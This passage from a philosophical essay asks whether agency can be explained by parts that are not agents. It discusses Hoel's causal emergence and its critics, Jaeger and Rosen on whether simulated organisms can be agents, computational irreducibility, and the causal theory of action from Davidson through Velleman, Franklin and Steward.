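The average over the four states is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits. If states 1, 2 and 3 are treated as a single state, G, the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. When the experimenter sets them equally often, each one's effect differs from the average effect by log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit, so EI is 1 bit. The coarse description has 0.19 bits more EI than the detailed one, a gain that Hoel calls causal emergence. The gain grows with the number of states that mix at random. With 999 such states and one that leads to itself, EI is about 0.01 bits for the detailed description and still 1 bit for the coarse one.

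Hoel compares this to error correction, which uses codes to send reliable messages over a noisy phone connection. In the example, the noise is the uncertainty about which of the three states comes next, and grouping the states removes it. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives thermodynamics as a typical case, where collisions between molecules look random but exact equations connect pressure and temperature.

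Causal emergence is possible even when every step is determined, as in most of the simulated organisms in earlier sections. Noise lowers EI, but EI is also low when many states lead to the same result. Hoel gives the example of six AND gates that involve no chance, where grouping raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits. Different states can also lead to the same result in the Game of Life, where an empty grid and a grid with a single on cell both lead to an empty grid.

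### How the weighting produces the gain

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that such results depend on how Hoel weights the interventions. He sets every state equally often at whichever level he is describing. Three in four interventions therefore fall on states 1, 2 and 3 in the detailed description, but only half fall on G in the coarse one, so the two calculations describe different experiments.

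In the four-state example, the whole gain came from the change of weights. Suppose the experimenter sets state 4 half of the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time, which matches the weights in the coarse description. States 1, 2 and 3 then each differ from the average by log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/6) = 1 bit, and state 4 differs by log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. The detailed description now has an EI of 1 bit, so the gain disappears. If the experimenter instead sets G three quarters of the time, the coarse description has an EI of only 0.81 bits.

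Eberhardt and Lee further object that Hoel's method sometimes groups states with different effects, which makes an intervention on the group ambiguous. They compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of cholesterol that may affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind one raises. In Hoel's theory, the effect of setting a group is an average over its members, and nothing in the system need correspond to that average. They also object that the method can give different results depending on whether one groups the states before or after looking two steps ahead. A coarse variable with these faults would be a poor model for a goal, since we expect "wants food" to have much the same consequences whichever brain state realises it.

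### Hoel's revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that a theory of emergence should not depend on one choice of weights, and he now bases his theory on two features of causes. A cause is sufficient to the extent that its effect reliably follows, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. One of his measures combines these features in a score between 0 and 1, which is EI divided by its maximum for n states, log₂ n (2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two).

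| Weights | Detailed description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| All states equal at each level | 0.81/2 = 0.41 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Matched, half on state 4 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Matched, a quarter on state 4 | 0.81/2 = 0.41 | 0.81/1 = 0.81 |

The coarse description now scores higher under all three weightings. *Consilience in Causation* reports a similar result for a range of other measures of causation, all of which showed some cases of causal emergence under different weightings. Hoel also rejects coarse descriptions that misrepresent how the detailed system develops over time, which partly answers the objection about ambiguity. Several levels can now contribute to a system's causal workings, whereas the first theory picked out a single best level. Hoel (2026) published the theory in much the same form in *Quantifying emergent complexity*.

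This resolves the objection about weights, but it also changes what the gain means. When the weights match, both descriptions of the four-state system contain the same amount of information, and the coarse one scores higher because its maximum is lower. In effect, the detailed description is marked down because it doesn't determine which of states 1, 2 and 3 comes next, while the coarse description doesn't distinguish between them. The detailed description is still enough to predict with certainty whether the system will stay in the group.

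Hoel would say that this confuses prediction with causation. His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the position of every molecule in the room could predict the reading, but that exact arrangement did not cause it in the sense of being necessary, because countless others would have produced the same reading. The room's temperature was necessary. This is a good reason to mention temperature when explaining the thermostat, much as Dennett's Martians ought to mention the stockbroker's order. It doesn't show that the molecules and their arrangement leave anything about the reading unexplained.

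### Two senses of "reducible"

An animat can be fully explained by its parts and still count as irreducible, because "reducible" has a structural sense as well as the explanatory one used so far. A system is structurally reducible if cutting it into parts, or describing it in the finest detail, loses nothing on some measure of causation. All 13 perfect task 1 animats are reducible in the explanatory sense, but only seven are structurally reducible when the measure is Φ.

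The two senses can't conflict, because researchers calculate Φ and effective information from the rules that the parts follow. Anyone who has an animat's transition table can work out its Φ, and two animats with the same parts in the same arrangement and state must have the same value. The parts therefore explain structural irreducibility. Aaronson describes Hoel and others as claiming that scientific reductionism is false, because large-scale systems can contain predictive information about their behaviour that doesn't reduce to information about their building blocks. Their examples don't show that reductionism is false in the explanatory sense. Hoel himself says that coarse descriptions can be fully reducible to detailed ones, and that only their gains in causation are not.

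The question of whether agency reduces to processes that are not agents uses "reduce" in the explanatory sense. A high Φ would be one more property of the whole to explain in terms of its parts. Requiring a Φ of zero would also be strange, because the two elements that pass a signal back and forth would then resist reduction while the chain of 36 would not, although neither contains anything like a goal and an animat would behave identically with either.

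Albantakis and colleagues argue instead that if an agent, its choice and its action are all large-scale causal structures, then we can't explain in purely reductionist terms why the agent chose one action over another. By "reductionist" they mean the view that only the smallest parts, taken individually, have causal power. An explanatory reduction doesn't require that view, because it includes how the parts are arranged and what they do jointly. We can explain the animat's move left as the joint effect of A, C and the first sensor, and then explain A and C by the gates inside them.

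Their work is a stronger argument against elimination, especially against Kim's exclusion argument. If a cause must be necessary for its effect as well as sufficient, the coarse state shared by many arrangements of the 72 parts is often a better candidate for the cause of a movement than the exact state of all 72. A defender of Kim could reply that this is a fact about which explanations people find useful, and the dependence on weights partly supports that reply. But the defender must still accept that changing A's output changes what the animat does, while many changes to the other gates inside A's box do not.

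## The argument that a simulated organism can only imitate an agent

A complete explanation of an animat explains an agent only if the animat is itself an agent. Some biologists and philosophers think that anything in a computer can only imitate an agent. If they are right, no evolutionary simulation can produce the organism that the demonstration requires, however well we understand the animat's mechanism.

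Johannes Jaeger, who works in the philosophy department of the University of Vienna, makes this argument at length in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He writes mainly against the hope of artificial general intelligence, but he means his argument to cover every algorithm. He doesn't appeal to anything mysterious. He thinks agency requires no cognition or intention, and that even a bacterium has it.

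### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger's main contrast with algorithms is that organisms manufacture themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and lipids. The proteins work only if they fold correctly, which requires regulated conditions inside the cell. A membrane with transport proteins maintains those conditions, and the cell has to make the membrane and the transport proteins too. A cell that stops this work falls apart, so staying alive is its primary goal, which nobody gave it. An algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how it performs.

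Being storable can't disqualify an algorithm from being an agent, since biologists also freeze *E. coli* and revive it later. The relevant difference is that a thawed bacterium must feed or die, while most programs don't have to do anything to keep existing. Making a program's bytes decay would reduce this difference, though the computer would still maintain the memory that held them.

Jaeger also points out that computers keep software separate from hardware, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, enzymes read the genome, and the genome encodes those same enzymes, so the "software" helps to make the "hardware" that reads it. A program in a robot doesn't do this, because somebody else has to supply the sensors and motors. But cells also have a partial division between the two, so the contrast is less sharp than Jaeger suggests. According to *How biological codes break causal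 chains to enable autonomy for organisms* (2023), a self-producing system must keep its stored information isolated from the physical processes that the information guides, and the genetic code provides this isolation. Still, a cell builds the enzymes that read its genome, whereas no program in Avida or BFF builds the processor that runs it.

The last contrast uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where every possible situation and option is defined in advance, and large worlds, where an organism must first work out which features matter. It can't do this by searching through the features, because it would first have to decide which ones to search, which would require another search, and so on without end. Jaeger says that even a bacterium copes with this problem, because it has evolved to tell nutrients from toxins. An algorithm never faces the problem,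 because it has access to its entire world at once and has no point of view.

The argument may be true of the program that runs a simulation, but it is false of the organisms inside it. The organism is the candidate for agency, and the program serves as its physics. An Avida organism on a trail senses only the cell beneath it. Beer's organism evolved to use width without anyone specifying that feature. If an evolved mechanism for picking out what matters is enough for agency in a bacterium, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough in a simulated organism.

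### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give a more specific reason why an algorithm's world is too small. Their argument starts from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with particular goals. A screwdriver can tighten a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They argue that nobody can list all such uses beforehand, though they don't claim the number is infinite. Each discovery opens further possibilities, which Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, calls the adjacent possible.

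One use of an object doesn't follow from another either. Someone who knows that an engine block can hold down paper can't deduce from that alone that it can crack coconuts. A planning program could deduce the second use only if someone had already told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a set of Lego bricks, whose design determines all the many ways they can fit together. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make things that the design doesn't cover. They conclude that no algorithm can reproduce everything an organism does. *Naturalizing relevance realization* extends the argument to the general ability to recognize what is relevant.

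A robot might hit the engine block by accident and discover its sharp corner, but it wouldn't know that this was progress towards opening the coconut. Without that knowledge, the search can take far longer. Suppose the robot has 100 possible moves and needs four particular ones in order. It needs about 400 tries on average if something signals each correct move, and about 100 million if nothing does. Similarly, no Avida population evolved the hardest logic function when that function alone earned a reward. But organisms face the same problem. Roli and colleagues say that crows and chimpanzees overcome it by making meaning, but that doesn't explain how the ability works or why a program couldn't have it.

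A more serious weakness of the argument is that a simulation doesn't need a list of uses. The step-counting organism in Avida used turn signals as jump distances and an instruction's position as the length of a path, though nobody had listed either use. Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that Avida's organisms exploit only what was implicit in the set-up, however surprising the result. But in that sense, using an engine block to crack coconuts was also implicit in the block's hardness. Bricks can't be cut in a simulation whose smallest parts are whole bricks, but they can be in one that simulates the plastic they are made of.

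Showing that organisms exceed all computation would require a further premise, that the physical processes underlying these uses can't be simulated closely enough. The impossibility of listing uses in everyday terms doesn't establish that premise. Roli and colleagues make a stronger point when they observe that evolutionary simulations have tended to stop becoming more complex. This could be due to a limit of algorithms or to the simulated worlds being small and having few materials, and the evidence doesn't yet distinguish these explanations.

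They also claim that an algorithm's output depends only on its input, not on the history of its own organisation. A LessWrong commenter objects, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, that a language model's trained weights are such a history. The Avida relearner is a simpler counterexample, because it turns left or right at the same signal depending on what happened to it earlier.

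### Rosen's closed loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen began developing an older and more mathematical argument in the 1950s. He used Aristotle's distinction between a material cause, what something is made from, and an efficient cause, what makes it. For a table, these are the wood and the carpenter. In the formula b = f(a), a is the material cause of b and f is the efficient cause. Rosen described an organism with three such formulas:

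B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

Here A is the nutrients, f is the metabolism (roughly, the cell's enzymes), B is the resulting network of reactions, and Φ is the repair process that replaces f. Something must also make Φ. If that were a new component, it would need a maker too, and the series would never end. Rosen avoided this by letting B make Φ, so the system produces all its own efficient causes. He called this closure to efficient causation and considered it the defining property of life. According to *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017), the step in which B makes Φ doesn't follow from the rest of the scheme and is better treated as an assumption about organisms.

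Rosen argued that no computable model could have this closure. He thought a computable system must split into separate parts, with each appearance of a component counting as a separate state. The loop would then unroll into an endless series, but he required a computation to stop after a finite number of steps.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, replied by solving the equations. They used the lambda calculus, a notation that can express anything a computer can calculate and lets a function take any function as its input, including itself. Writing fA for f applied to A, the three equations combine into one:

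f = ((fA)f)(fA)

This equation defines f in terms of itself, but such equations can have solutions. For example, x = x/2 + 3 has the solution x = 6. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that solves every equation of the form f = Gf, because YG = G(YG). If G is the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. In programming terms, one program writes a second, which writes a third, which writes the first. The process may run forever, but the theory of computation has always included programs that don't stop. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) confirms that a solution of this kind exists, and *Integral Biomathics* reports that other critics also found Rosen's central proof wrong.

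The equations also have a simpler solution, in which f, B and Φ are all the same program, one that returns itself whatever its input. This program satisfies all three equations but does nothing that resembles living. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that their own solution proves only that computable closure is possible and doesn't model a metabolism. They also suspect that a full model of life might be impossible to compute for other reasons, such as chaotic processes that a simulation in separate steps can't follow accurately.

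Some of Rosen's defenders answered that his loop is impredicative, meaning it defines something by referring to a collection that includes the thing itself. They argued that nothing impredicative is computable. Mossio and colleagues replied that the loop is circular but not impredicative, and that some impredicative systems are computable. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had used the argument, later accepted that impredicativity doesn't imply non-computability.

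Roli and colleagues offer a better reply. They accept the solution and take Rosen to mean that every formal model of an organism leaves out some behaviour. One can extend the model to include it, but the new model will leave out something else. They compare this to Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. But this wouldn't separate organisms from programs, since no algorithm can answer every question about what programs will do either. A demonstration also needs only one simulated agent, which doesn't have to do everything a living organism can.

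### A storm that wets nothing

Jaeger makes two objections that are easy to confuse. One is that no program could reproduce an agent's behaviour. The other is that even a perfect simulation of an agent would not be an agent, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. He grants that algorithms can imitate self-production, but argues that the imitation would be incomplete and lack the right kind of embodiment.

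The objection about behaviour depends on the claim that programs can't repair themselves, look for new kinds of food or improvise with what they find. A simulated organism that did all three would refute that claim. A defender of the objection could still say that no program does everything an organism does, but that wouldn't show that the simulated organism wasn't an agent.

The storm objection would still apply after any such success, because it isn't about behaviour. Roli and colleagues concede that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation from a real agent. They mention a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that moved away whenever visitors tried to touch it, seemingly on purpose, although a simple feedback mechanism controlled it. They answer that their account of agency also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This distinguishes a bacterium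 from the dot, but not from a simulated organism that repairs itself.

Mossio and colleagues accept a precise version of the storm objection, taken from Rosen. A computer has one efficient cause, the part that reads and carries out instructions, and no computer makes that part by running a program. The enzymes in a simulated cell are data and don't speed up any reaction. The processor changes numbers to represent what enzymes would do. The simulated structures can build and maintain one another, but only because the processor carries out the changes. In this sense, Mossio and colleagues agree that life is not computable.

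The best reply is that some simulations have the property they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, and Avida's programs really copy themselves. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness requires water, but it does wet simulated ground, and a simulated organism likewise acts on simulated surroundings. Whether a simulated organism can be an agent therefore depends on whether the definition makes agency more like wetness, which requires a physical substance, or more like addition, which a program can perform. Dennett's definition allows simulated agents, and that of Barandiaran and colleagues arguably does too. Jaeger's excludes every simulated organism because it requires a system to make its own physical parts.

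His requirement isn't arbitrary. A cell can replace many of the parts it depends on, whereas a simulated organism can do nothing if its processor breaks. One could object that a cell doesn't produce the laws of physics either, but those laws, unlike a processor, can't break. Someone who thinks agency consists in this kind of physical upkeep has good reason to deny that Avida contains any agents.

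That denial is compatible with explanatory reduction. A simulation of a storm isn't wet, but it can explain real storms by showing how air, heat and moisture interact to produce them. If a simulation showed how the parts of a bacterium keep it alive and guide it to food, it would similarly help to explain a real bacterium, which is an agent by Jaeger's definition. Only the real bacterium would be an agent, but its parts would still not be agents.

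### Processes that nobody can foresee without running them

Jaeger denies that such an explanation would be a reduction. He says organisms break no physical laws but aren't reducible to physics and chemistry, because physical law doesn't predict their behaviour. Organisms build their own constraints, such as enzymes and membranes, which channel the processes that build further constraints. But the laws of physics don't predict what a thermostat will do either, unless we also know how its parts are arranged. If Jaeger means that even the laws, the complete arrangement and any chance events together don't determine the behaviour, he is claiming strong emergence, and self-made constraints aren't evidence for it.

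In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) bases a theory of agency on unpredictability alone. A process is computationally irreducible if no method of finding out what it will do is much faster than running it. The glider's movement across an empty grid is reducible, because we can work out without running the grid that after four million generations the glider will be a million cells further down and a million further right.

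Azadi's example of an irreducible process is Rule 110, a cellular automaton with a single row of cells. A cell will be off at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, if all three are off, or if only its left neighbour is on. Otherwise, it will be on. These rules completely explain every change in every cell. Yet patterns in Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so nobody has a general shortcut for working out what a complicated row will look like after a million steps. A complete mechanistic explanation of a process therefore doesn't always let us predict its results.

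The theory's formal definition also supports this point, though unintentionally. It requires the shortest program that produces the outcome from the starting state to be about as long as the number of steps in the run. But a program can always produce the outcome by applying the rule that many times, and for a long run this program is much shorter. For a million steps of Rule 110, it needs 8 bits for the rule table, about 20 bits for the number of steps, and a fixed amount for the instructions to apply the table. By this definition, no sufficiently long run of any fixed rule would be irreducible. The informal definition, which concerns the time a prediction takes, is more useful.

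Azadi defines an autonomous agent as a system with internal states that don't depend only on its present input, actions that come partly from those states, and two-way interaction with its surroundings. He argues that any such agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation. If so, some questions about its future are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers them correctly for every starting state. The proof uses the agent to run arbitrary programs, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

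The argument depends mostly on the condition about arbitrary goals, which excludes ordinary agents. *E. coli* seeks food and has no need to run arbitrary programs. An animat arguably meets the three parts of the definition, but its network has only 64 possible states and its trials last 36 steps, so anyone can answer every question about a trial by running it. Azadi lists the assumption of unlimited resources as a limitation.

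Azadi's theory also conflicts with the argument he borrows from Jaeger. He cites Jaeger as having conclusively shown that artificial systems can't be agents, but Azadi's own definition of autonomy doesn't exclude programs. Jaeger regards computational irreducibility as a form of weak emergence that programs have, and denies that it makes them agents. He seems right about this, since Rule 110 is as hard to predict as any process in Azadi's theory but pursues no goal.

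Azadi's proposal resembles the view that agency is an observer's ignorance, though he bases it on limits that apply to every observer. But he overlooks how predictable agents often are. Dennett's intentional stance is useful because it lets people predict where an agent will end up without following each step. Nobody can predict when a particular *E. coli* cell will next tumble, but the cell will very likely drift towards food.

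## A person who decides, and the explanation that leaves the person out

Everyone agrees that people are agents, so the human case raises a different doubt from the simulated ones. The doubt is that explaining an agent by its parts may leave the agent out. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote. Her arm rises because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier events in her brain. The philosopher Eric Marcus discusses a similar case, in which a woman raises her hand to ask a question. He notes that once we imagine tracing the physiology, it is hard to see what her intention contributes.

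In the standard theory of action, her state of mind is one of the causes of her vote. Donald Davidson published a simple version in 1963. In his account, the committee member wants the motion to pass and believes that raising her arm will help. This desire and belief make her vote reasonable from her point of view, and they also cause her arm to rise. Davidson required reasons to be causes as well because a person can have one reason for doing something and yet do it for another. The member may also want to please the chair, who supports the motion. Either desire would make sense of her vote, but she acted on the one that caused her to raise her arm. Many philosophers now add intentions as separate states, since she may have decided last week how to vote.

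An action can also have results that nobody intended. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone turns on a light, which alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one event with two descriptions, and it is an action because the person intended it under one of them. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient didn't intend the movement under any description, so it isn't an action.

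Some evidence that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything comes from movements that people had no reason to make at one moment rather than another. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. Activity that normally precedes such movements began about 350 milliseconds before the conscious urge, and Libet concluded that people don't consciously start their movements. Aaron Schurger and colleagues later modelled the timing as random brain activity crossing a threshold, which determines when people move only if reasons don't. The committee member has reasons for her vote, and the chair sets the time. The standard theory doesn't require her to be thinking about those reasons. In Davidson's example, a cook adds spice to improve a stew without being aware of his motives,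 but would have reasoned that way if he had been.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

A more persistent problem is that a desire and a belief can cause the right movement by accident, as with Davidson's unnerved climber. Suppose the member's employer opposes the motion, and her desire to support it makes her so nervous that her arm jerks upwards just as the chair calls for votes in favour. Her desire and belief have caused the movement they gave her reason to make, but she hasn't raised her arm.

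Roderick Chisholm described an accident that happens later in the chain. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew does act, since he is driving, and his plan leads to the death he wanted, but he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally.

One way to exclude the nervous jerk is to require that the intention guide the movement while it happens. If the chair said "left hands only", a member who was voting would switch arms, but a nervous jerk would continue. Guidance may not be enough, though. Suppose the member's arm is paralysed, and a neurologist who can read her intentions stimulates the muscles to carry them out. The movement follows every change in her intention, yet arguably the neurologist, not the member, raises the arm.

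Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way for a desire and belief to cause an action. Alvin Goldman thought this was a task for empirical research, which suits explanatory reduction better than reduction by definition. A definition has to cover every possible agent, so one strange case can refute it. An explanation of this vote only has to trace how the member's intention moved her arm and show how that differs from the way nervousness would have moved it. Neither causal process involves any part that has goals.

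### The disappearing agent

Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, objects that an explanation of the vote can include the right desire, belief and intention, with nothing going wrong between them, and still leave out the person who votes. In such an explanation, the desire and belief cause an intention, the intention causes the arm to rise, and the member is only the place where these events occur. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of this as the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

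Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to resolve a small disagreement. His replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had already produced a decision to end the friendship. That decision caused his remarks, but he didn't know about it, and he seems to have played no part himself. Harry Frankfurt had used the example of an addict whose craving moves him to take a drug although he wishes it wouldn't.

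Frankfurt proposed that people fully take part in an action when they also want the desire behind it to move them. The addict lacks this second-order desire. But Gary Watson pointed out that people can disown second-order desires too, and adding a third level would only repeat the problem. Watson suggested instead that the desire behind the action should reflect the person's values. Velleman replied that people can feel alienated from their values as well.

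He therefore looked for a motive that a person can't disown while remaining an agent, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. To reject a motive, a person has to consider whether there is good reason to act on it, and this desire drives that consideration, even when the motive being considered is the desire itself.

The desire to act on reasons could also do what we expect of a person who chooses between conflicting motives. Suppose the member's wish to please her employer has a strength of 5, and her wish to see the motion pass has a strength of 4. If she judges that the motion has the better reasons behind it, her desire to act on reasons adds 2 to the weaker wish, and she votes for the motion because 6 outweighs 5. Nobody can measure motives like this, but the example shows how a person could side with the weaker of two motives without being an extra cause. Velleman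 builds a wider theory on a similar idea in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, where he argues that people can act for reasons only because action has an aim that makes it action.

Alfred Mele objects that no desire can be the agent, because desires don't deliberate and decide as agents do. He thinks the man who offends his friend does take part, though defectively. Velleman can answer that the desire only has to play the agent's role, not literally be the agent, but it may not be able to play the whole role. A desire to act for some reason or other may be impossible to lose while remaining an agent, but it wouldn't lead the agent to favour better reasons over worse ones. A desire to act for the best reasons would, but people can lose that desire and still act.

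We may not need to find any such part. Beer explained what his circle catcher did without finding a part that stood for its decision. A person's decision might similarly involve many processes, none of which does the agent's job alone. *Agency and Alienation* also rejects the search for an agent inside the mind, and holds that we should look at the agent's place in the world. It concludes that we must abandon the standard theory's naturalistic assumptions. Beer's case suggests otherwise, because his explanation included the organism's body and surroundings and still consisted only of equations.

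### Whether a person's parts can do her work

In 2014 Christopher Franklin defended what he called a functional reduction of the agent. Runyan, in *Events, agents, and settling whether and how one intervenes*, calls this an "enriched" version of the theory that mental events cause actions. A functional reduction first describes what something does and then identifies what does it. For example, one might define a heart as whatever pumps blood and then find that a muscle does this. Franklin described the agent's role as judging between motives and determining what to do. If a state the person identifies with plays this role, the explanation still includes the person.

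Two years later, Franklin, in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist*, set out an argument against all such reductions. He calls it the "It Ain't Me" argument, and in slightly simplified form it runs as follows:

1. A person determines her own decision only if she judges between her motives and decides on that basis.
2. If states and events inside her do this, then she does it only if she is identical to some of them.
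3. No person is identical to any set of states and events.
4. So if states and events do all of this, she doesn't determine her own decision.

In *A Minimal Libertarianism* (2018), Franklin still treated the argument as an unsolved challenge and said he was uncertain whether agency can be reduced. In his review of the book, Randolph Clarke suggests in response that processes made up of events could fully constitute a person's deciding, without any event standing in for the person. On this view, many different processes could constitute the deciding, and it would be as real as they are.

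If Clarke is right, the argument fails at its second step. A committee passes a motion when enough members raise their arms. The committee isn't identical to those arm movements, because it exists before and after the vote, yet it passes the motion through its members' votes. Franklin could reply that a person, unlike a committee, does something beyond what her parts do, but the argument can't assume this because it is the question at issue.

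### The person as a cause

Philosophers who defend agent causation think that a person is a further cause of her actions. Thomas Reid wrote in 1788 that an agent has power over the decisions of his own will. Chisholm argued in the 1960s that a free action can't be the inevitable result of earlier events, because the person would have no control over it, and can't be uncaused, because it would be chance. He concluded that the person causes it. On this view, her causing the action doesn't consist in her desires or beliefs causing anything.

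C. D. Broad objected that this makes the timing of an action mysterious. The committee member exists all day, so if the cause is simply the member, nothing about the cause explains why her arm goes up at noon and not at eleven. The chair's call for votes would explain the timing, but that is an event. Davidson added that calling the agent the cause explains nothing. Another objection is that substances have their causal powers because of their properties. A stone breaks a window because it is heavy and moving, and on this view, saying that the stone was the cause is shorthand for those facts. *Agents and Their Actions* denies that "an agent caused an event" is shorthand for one event causing another.

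In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Derk Pereboom uses a version of the objection to argue that undetermined decisions could be free only if agents caused them, although he thinks the empirical evidence counts against agent causation. Suppose the member's reasons give her a 70% chance of voting for the motion. If we could replay the moment many times, she would vote for it in about seven replays out of ten. Her desires, beliefs and character are the same at the start of every replay, so they don't settle which way she votes. Pereboom concludes that if only such states cause her vote, the outcome is a matter of luck. But the person is also the same at the start of every replay, so it's unclear how naming her as the cause removes the luck.

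Franklin argues that agent causation is possible even if earlier events determine a person's decisions, though it is often thought not to be. Defenders of the theory usually allow a person's motives to make a decision more or less likely. In Franklin's example, a student named Jones has motives that give him a 0.7 probability of causing a decision to go to Yale instead of Harvard. If 0.7 is possible, 1 should be possible too. Timothy O'Connor had argued that nothing could cause the complex event of an agent causing a decision. An earlier event can bring about a sequence of events by causing the first one, but the first part of agent causation is a person, and a person isn't the kind of thing that can be an effect. Franklin answers that this rules out only one way of causing such an event.

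If Franklin is right, determinism and reduction are separate issues. A deterministic simulation would not refute agent causation, because defenders of agent causation could still say that the organism itself was a cause whose effects were inevitable. But adding that cause would not change any prediction, and an explanation without it would still account for everything the organism did. Taggart (2025), in *Supporting an agent-causal libertarian account of free will*, instead uses a variant of Franklin's argument to support the view that free decisions are undetermined.

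### Matters that animals settle

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), extends the dispute from people to animals. She argues that agency itself, not just human free will, is incompatible with determinism. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other moment. In her view, cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms are agents, and they have what she calls two-way powers, which they can use or refrain from using.

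Steward believes that substances are causes everywhere, including stones and molecules, so agent causation alone isn't what conflicts with determinism. The conflict comes from the idea that agents settle matters. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs her argument in roughly this way:

1. Whenever an agent acts, she settles something at that moment, such as whether her arm goes up.
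2. Nobody can settle at a given moment what was already settled before it.
3. If determinism is true, everything was settled long before any agent existed.
4. So if determinism is true, there are no agents.

On Clarke's reading, an action settles whether something happens if the action guarantees the answer and nothing earlier did. A book note on *A Metaphysics For Freedom* explains that Steward infers that determinism is false, since there clearly are agents. That is a large conclusion about physics to draw from the concept of action. If physicists discovered a deterministic theory that fitted all the evidence, people would probably decide that a cat can chase a mouse without an open future, and few would decide that no cat had ever chased one.

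Clarke's main reply is that "settle" has more than one meaning. He imagines reading about the Kennedy assassination until he settles what he believes, in the sense of making up his mind, about whether Oswald acted alone. If determinism is true, the distant past had already settled what he would believe, in the sense of guaranteeing it, but it hadn't made up his mind for him. He can therefore still settle the question in the first sense. People also say "it's up to you" without implying that the future is open, as when a professor tells a student that the rules allow either of two courses.

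Steward grants that, in a weaker sense of "settle", the fall of the third domino in a row of four may settle whether the fourth falls, even if both falls were inevitable once the first went over. She holds that agency requires the stronger sense, in which the matter stays open until the moment of action. Clarke reports that at a meeting in 2014 she pointed to further argument later in her book, but he couldn't identify it. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also thinks the claim that agency is incompatible with determinism needs a stronger case. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) accepts Steward's rejection of the standard theory and of the view that causes work only from the bottom up, but maintains that a non-reductive account of agency is possible in a deterministic world.

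Simulated organisms can test part of Steward's view. Suppose researchers evolve a simulated spider that builds webs, repairs them and gives up on prey that is too dangerous. Any random numbers come from a formula, so the same starting value always produces the same run. By Steward's argument, this spider isn't an agent. Now suppose the researchers replace the formula with readings from a radioactive source. Nothing earlier determines when its atoms decay. The spider behaves much as before and controls its legs no better, but some of what it does is no longer determined in advance.

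Steward wouldn't have to call the modified spider an agent, since she accepts that an unstable atom, which isn't an agent, settles something when it emits a particle. But she would have to say that the radioactive source supplied a condition for agency that the original spider lacked. It is hard to see why this condition matters so much when it improves neither the spider's control nor its response to prey. Clarke and others similarly argue that merely removing determinism gives a person no new power.

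The deterministic spider would show that animal-like behaviour doesn't require an open future, so we couldn't infer from a real spider's behaviour that it settles matters in Steward's sense. This wouldn't show that real spiders are determined, or refute Steward by itself, since she would deny that the deterministic spider was an agent. Refuting her would take an independent reason to call it one, which Clarke's weaker sense of settling offers. The relearner in Avida turns left or right at a signal according to what it stored after its own mistakes, so in Clarke's sense its record settles which way it turns, even though the whole run was inevitable.

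### An abstraction for whom?

Wentworth hoped to explain agents by abstraction. In 2022 a contributor to an online discussion objected that such explanations are circular, because if an agent is only an abstraction, someone has to do the abstracting, and that someone is presumably an agent. Rocks are abstractions too, but a rock doesn't seem to need anyone to describe it. Another contributor asked why the same problem didn't arise for the *Odyssey*, which is also an abstraction. The first contributor agreed that it did, but thought it was more obvious with agents.

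The difference is that the definition of an agent would refer to agents. Suppose something is an agent if, and only if, some agent can usefully predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In a world that contains Ann, Ben and a stone, Ann and Ben can predict each other in this way, but nobody can usefully predict the stone in this way. The definition fits if Ann and Ben are agents, because an agent can predict each of them. It fits equally well if there are no agents, because then no agent can predict anyone. So we can't use the definition to work out whether this world contains two agents or none.

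Some replies to the objection appeal to Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, there may be no further fact about whether a chess program is an agent, but there is a fact about whether we predict it better by assuming that it wants to win. On that assumption, even a weak player who can't find the program's best move can rule out many bad ones. The definition is still circular if "we" has to mean agents, but a predictor doesn't have to be an agent. Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions by calculation, and the computer that performs such a calculation may not want anything. If the definition refers to such a calculation instead of "some agent", Ann and Ben count as agents even if no one is there to predict them.

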